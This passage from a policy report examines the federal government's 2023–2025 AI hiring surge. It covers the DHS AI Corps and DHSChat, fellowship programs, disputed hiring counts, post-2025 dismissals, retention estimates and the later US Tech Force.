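Boyce saw an advantage in the training model's mistakes. Real interviews often go through an interpreter, and details get lost or don't quite fit together, so some invented or inconsistent answers made the practice more realistic. That is a sensible use of an unreliable technology, and Boyce's experience doing the officers' job probably helped.

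DHS credited the Corps with helping to create the investigations tool but said less about what the Corps did for the other two pilots. As findings, DHS reported only general lessons and users' opinions, with no measure of whether reports were accurate or officers interviewed people better.

The Corps' most visible product was DHSChat, an internal chatbot that the department launched on 17 December 2024. DHS had let employees use commercial chatbots since 2023, but only with public information. DHSChat used similar technology inside the department's secure systems, so staff could also give it nonpublic material. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) lists summarizing long documents, writing computer code and repetitive work such as data entry among its uses. DHSChat was available to about 19,000 headquarters employees and to selected pilot users in ten of the department's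 agencies, so most of DHS's roughly 260,000 personnel did not yet have it.

DHS also limited what staff could enter into DHSChat. It intended to keep out Social Security numbers, medical records and personal information about refugees and asylum seekers, and it prohibited classified information and especially sensitive details about critical infrastructure. These rules protected people's privacy, but they also made DHSChat easier to use for office paperwork than for individual immigration cases.

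HSToday's *DHS Launches DHSChat* presented the launch as a success for the AI Corps. Mayorkas made the narrower claim that the Corps had helped build the product quickly. According to MeriTalk, specialists in cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights from across DHS had worked on DHSChat's safeguards.

There was little evidence yet of how much work DHSChat saved. The launch announcement gave an example from grant communications, where the technology could increase staff's capacity by up to 25%. But that figure was a best case, and DHSChat had only just become available across headquarters. Mayorkas told Axios that it was at an early stage and that DHS would surely find flaws in it.

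MeriTalk also reported that the Corps had worked on 20 AI-related projects by December. That is a lot for a team that had ten announced members in June, and in some cases the work may have been just a short evaluation or advice.

### Spreading specialists out or keeping them together

The fellowships reached far more of the government than the Corps could. PIF's 11 AI fellows went to eight agencies and the Digital Corps' 70 fellows to 19, including agencies that would have struggled to recruit a team of AI specialists. But the PIF fellows at the Energy Department and the housing regulator were each the only member of their class there. A lone fellow can advise executives and try out ideas, but usually needs the agency's own engineers to build and maintain anything substantial.

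DHS could put a product manager, a data scientist and an engineer on the same project, and Boyce planned the Corps around such mixed teams. DHS could also keep them on a long project. The vacancy notice included a possible one-year probation, which suggests that the jobs were permanent, whereas a PIF fellow's year could end before a large project did. The Digital Corps fell between the two, offering two years on loan and then the prospect of a permanent job.

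The Digital Corps had another advantage: GSA hired its fellows before lending them out. LawAI contrasts this with the Presidential Management Fellows, an older program for early-career staff in which OPM chose finalists and left agencies to decide whether to hire them. Over the ten years before that program closed in 2025, about half of the finalists did not get a federal job.

Funding limited both approaches. GSA's fellowships drew on a fund with a legal ceiling, and agencies' payments for fellows counted toward that ceiling. The Task Force asked Congress to remove it so that the programs could grow. Biden's budget proposal for fiscal year 2025 included $2 million to expand PIF and the Digital Corps, $20 million for AI and technology staff at USDS, and $8 million to hire AI staff for digital service teams at eleven agencies.

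A department's own team also depends heavily on that department's leaders. Mayorkas and Hysen had championed the Corps, and Mayorkas was due to leave in January 2025. In December he told Axios he intended to explain to the incoming administration why DHS's investment in AI was valuable. By then the Corps had nearly reached its planned size, but none of its members had served a full year.

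## How many were hired and how many stayed

The Biden administration published three counts of the people hired in the talent surge, including those in the fellowships and the DHS AI Corps. By 31 March 2024, five months after the order, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly and the fellowship programs had hired 22, for a total of at least 172. The White House reported over 200 hires on 26 July and over 250 on 30 October, the order's first anniversary. The October count was the last official one.

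### Half the target or a third

In December 2024, Federal News Network's *Trump administration’s AI team comes into focus* described the 250 hires as more than halfway to a goal of 500 by the end of fiscal year 2025. With nine months left, that made the campaign look comfortably ahead. But the AI and Tech Talent Task Force had presented the 500 as an addition to the people agencies had already hired and those the fellowships planned to hire over the summer:

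| Period | Hires | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 172+ made | 172 |
| 1 April to 31 August 2024 | 72+ planned | 244 |
| 1 September 2024 to 30 September 2025 | 500+ planned | 744 |

The 250 hires were about a third of the planned total of 744. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also treats the 500 as additional. The 744 was a minimum, because the fellowship programs had not yet decided how many people to hire in the last period.

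By the end of October 2024, the government had made more than 244 hires, about a third of the 744 planned. The plan implied 244 by the end of August, so the government was at most two months behind. Agencies had averaged about 21 hires a month in the first year. To make the rest on time, they would have needed about 45 a month. The administration changed with eight months of the plan left, so nobody knows whether agencies could have doubled their pace.

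Reaching 744 would still have left agencies over 350 people short of what they said they needed to meet current needs, which implies a total of about 1,100. The Task Force also surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and more than half said their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. The survey was small and the Task Force did not explain how it chose the respondents, so it only loosely supports the agencies' estimate.

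The Defense Department had far larger plans, which the Task Force excluded from its totals. The department intended to hire over 2,500 people for AI and AI-enabling roles by fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal year 2025. In December 2023 GAO found that the department had not assigned anyone responsibility for finishing the definition and identification of its AI workforce, and by August 2024 the department had still not carried out GAO's recommendations. The hiring figures are therefore somewhat suspect, since it is hard to see how the department could have reliably counted new AI staff without first settling who belonged to its AI workforce.

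### Problems with the counts

The three counts were self-reported and broadly defined, and they may not have covered the same kinds of people. By October the White House had switched from counting "AI and AI-enabling" hires to counting "AI practitioners". The July total covered both national security and other missions, but the White House didn't say whether it included any Defense Department hires. If it did, it can't have included many, because the department was planning to hire thousands.

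The totals are also hard to reconcile with the figures for individual programs. The government-wide count rose by roughly 80 between the end of March and the end of October. Over the same months, the US Digital Corps took on more than 40 fellows for AI-related projects, PIF added 11, and the DHS AI Corps grew to 31. Those three programs account for the whole increase, leaving almost nothing for the other agencies that had supplied most of the early hires. Either hiring at those agencies nearly stopped, or the White House was rounding down heavily or using a narrower definition by October.

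Some of the early hires probably had little to do with Biden's order. Even with direct hire authority and strong backing from its leaders, DHS took 20 weeks from launching the AI Corps to announcing its first ten members. Yet agencies had reported more than 150 hires within 22 weeks of the order. Many of these hires had probably applied for jobs that agencies were already trying to fill. The Task Force counted everyone hired since the order, whether or not the order led to their hiring.

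None of the three counts shows how many people worked on AI safety. The White House science and budget offices had a way to sort the jobs. In July 2024 GAO verified that they had divided the priority work into three groups:

- AI safety and security
- equity, civil rights and privacy
- responsible and effective government use of AI

The White House published only the total number of hires, without a count by group. The total doesn't show whether the surge built up the government's ability to test dangerous models or mainly its ability to run chatbots.

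Brookings, which is outside the administration, found 318 federal technical job listings that explicitly mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. The 2024 listings made up about 8% of federal technical listings that year. This supports the claim that agencies were looking for more AI specialists, although some of the growth may have come before the surge. Job listings can't confirm how many people were hired.

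### GAO's audit

GAO gave all 13 requirements its top rating based on documents and interviews with officials. It did not assess whether the new employees were good at their jobs, whether agencies used them well or whether they stayed.

A requirement could also be rated fully implemented if it was met late. GSA was due to issue a framework for approving AI cloud products in January 2024 and issued the final version on 27 June, yet GAO rated that requirement fully implemented. The delay is a reason to be cautious about the White House's October statement that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule.

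GAO also repeated OMB's hiring figures without describing any check of its own. It concluded that the recruitment plans would probably help the government gain AI expertise faster. The forecast was reasonable in September 2024, but GAO had no way to test it.

### What changed in January 2025

Trump revoked 78 Biden-era actions on 20 January, including Executive Order 14110, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That document's statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy, climate policy and regulation, but does not mention AI or the hiring campaign.

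A second order (Federal Register, 2025) justified the change in AI policy by describing existing policies as barriers to American innovation. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The order did not direct them to dismiss AI staff.

The new administration kept much of the structure that the recruits had joined. OMB kept the role of chief AI officer and agencies' public lists of AI uses, according to Brookings. On 3 April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people with experience designing, deploying and scaling AI systems.

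By then, many of the people already doing such work had left. Bennett (2025) reported in TIME, citing former officials in the affected offices, that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation led by Elon Musk, had fired hundreds of recent technology hires. Most of them were on probation or had fixed-term appointments. Others lost their jobs when DOGE took over the US Digital Service, which became the US DOGE Service, and when Musk closed 18F, a GSA technology office that had helped build the IRS's free tax filing program.

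Job listings for AI specialists fell as well. Brookings counted 160 listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. That is about half the number of AI listings in 2024 alone, although the 2024 figure was not limited to full-time jobs.

### How many recruits stayed

The only published estimate for the whole surge comes from Angelica Quirarte, who had helped run the Tech to Gov job fairs before the Biden administration hired her in early 2024. She told TIME that she had helped recruit about 250 AI experts and that about 10% of them were still in government, which would be roughly 25 people.

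Quirarte knew the recruits as well as anyone, and other former officials told TIME that the new administration had pushed most of them out. But she had resigned 23 days into Trump's term, more than two months before the article appeared, and TIME did not explain how she arrived at the figure. The White House and OMB did not respond to TIME's requests for comment.

Later evidence from the Digital Corps suggests that Quirarte's 10% estimate was too low. Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, reported for GSA that 71 fellows had just completed the program and 87% of them, about 62, were continuing in full-time government jobs. Most of these graduates must have started their two-year fellowships in August 2024, in the class of 70 that included more than 40 fellows on AI-related projects. If nearly all of that class finished, the Digital Corps alone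 still had more AI recruits in April 2025 than Quirarte's estimate implies for the entire government.

Quirarte may have left these fellows out of her 250, but the official count of the same size seems to have included them. GSA's figures are also hard to reconcile with Fortune (2026), which said DOGE gutted the Digital Corps in 2025. Fortune may have meant the program's staff or an earlier class, but most of the 2024 class remained.

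Roughly 80 of the 250 recruits joined after March 2024 and were still in their first year when Trump took office, but the earliest of the other 172 had already finished a one-year probation. Brookings notes that probation can last up to three years at some agencies, which would have exposed more people to dismissal. Even so, dismissals of probationary staff could explain a 90% loss only in combination with expiring terms, closed offices and many resignations.

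Resignations seem to have mattered most at DHS. Michael Boyce, the director of the AI Corps, has said that its members resigned and that none were fired while he was there. This is consistent with Quirarte's estimate, which was of how many people remained, not how many had been fired. She had resigned herself, describing a workplace where people operated "out of fear". Boyce's account weakens the claim that DOGE fired nearly everyone, but it covers only one department and only the period before he left, and the Corps was less than a fifth of the surge.

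The Corps appears to have ended by 2026. The technology news site FedScoop cited reports that the team had disbanded and its remaining members had been reassigned. Some members therefore stayed at DHS, but FedScoop did not say how many. DHS as a whole had lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months. The Secret Service, which is part of DHS, was planning a similar AI working group, and the official promoting it called the Corps "a great model".

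Some recruits would have left under any president. The 32 PIF fellows who joined in 2024, about an eighth of the 250 recruits, were due to finish during 2025 unless they found another federal job. The program continued on a smaller scale. Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026) reported a class of 17 for ten agencies. GSA presented the class as serving Trump's goal of building a highly skilled federal technology workforce.

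Most of the recruits had probably left by the spring of 2025, though considerably more than 25 probably remained. A more precise estimate would require matching a list of the people hired against personnel records. OPM publishes departures by occupation, but AI has no occupation code, so its figures don't separate out the surge's recruits. Brookings, writing a year after TIME, still found it unclear how many had left.

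### The administration's explanation

Scott Kupor, the OPM director, defended the cuts in general terms in March 2026, telling Fortune that cutting and hiring were part of the same effort to put "the right talent" in "the right roles". He also said the government lacked some of the skills it needed to modernize its technology.

This explanation is weak because agencies did not compare people's skills with the work they needed done. An employee's probation status depends mainly on when they started the job, so a machine-learning engineer hired in 2024 was easier to dismiss than a less useful colleague hired in 2014. The administration has not published a reason for letting AI specialists in particular go. Most likely, nobody singled them out, and DOGE removed recent hires because the law made them easy to dismiss.

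At the Digital Corps graduation in July 2026, Kupor said the government had "starved for talent", according to Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). The graduates of this Biden-era program had worked on projects such as speeding up the Agriculture Department's environmental reviews. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, pointed out that Biden's officials had also used Kupor's preferred recruiting methods, including shared job postings and special technology programs.

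### The US Tech Force

The largest of the new programs is the US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025. It recruits mainly early-career technologists for two years. OPM reviews applications centrally before agencies choose among the candidates. The goal for the first group was 1,000 people, who would work with technology companies on the government's AI infrastructure, among other things.

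Hiring started slowly. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), the numbers developed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Around April | OPM began offering candidates to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, 10 of whom had started work |
| June | About 60 had started work |
| 17 November | About 500 had started work |

After eleven months the Tech Force had reached half its goal. Kupor counted only people who had started work, and his total was still about twice what the AI talent surge reported after a full year. But the totals cover different groups, since the Tech Force hires engineers for technology work in general, while the surge counted AI specialists and people in supporting roles, many of them senior. Five hundred junior engineers are also a modest addition to a government in which DHS alone had recently lost more than 800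 IT managers.

Former Biden officials had predicted that the dismissals would make recruiting harder. Deirdre Mulligan, who had directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office, told TIME that many people would now think twice about working for the government. The Tech Force did start slowly, but the problems that federal officials described arose after candidates had applied, so the slow start does not show that she was right. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that onboarding took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's program for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post.

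These are much the same obstacles that the surge's hiring rules were supposed to reduce. Direct hire authority for AI jobs was still available and would have let managers avoid veterans' preference, so at least some Tech Force hiring must have used another route. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would meet its goal. Kupor plans to add recruiting drives for individual departments, modeled on one OPM launched with NASA in March.

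The Tech Force also lacks the Digital Corps' built-in route to a permanent job. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, November 2026) describes a House bill that would give Tech Force recruits a faster way to stay on. Without such a change, the first recruits' two-year terms will end in 2028.
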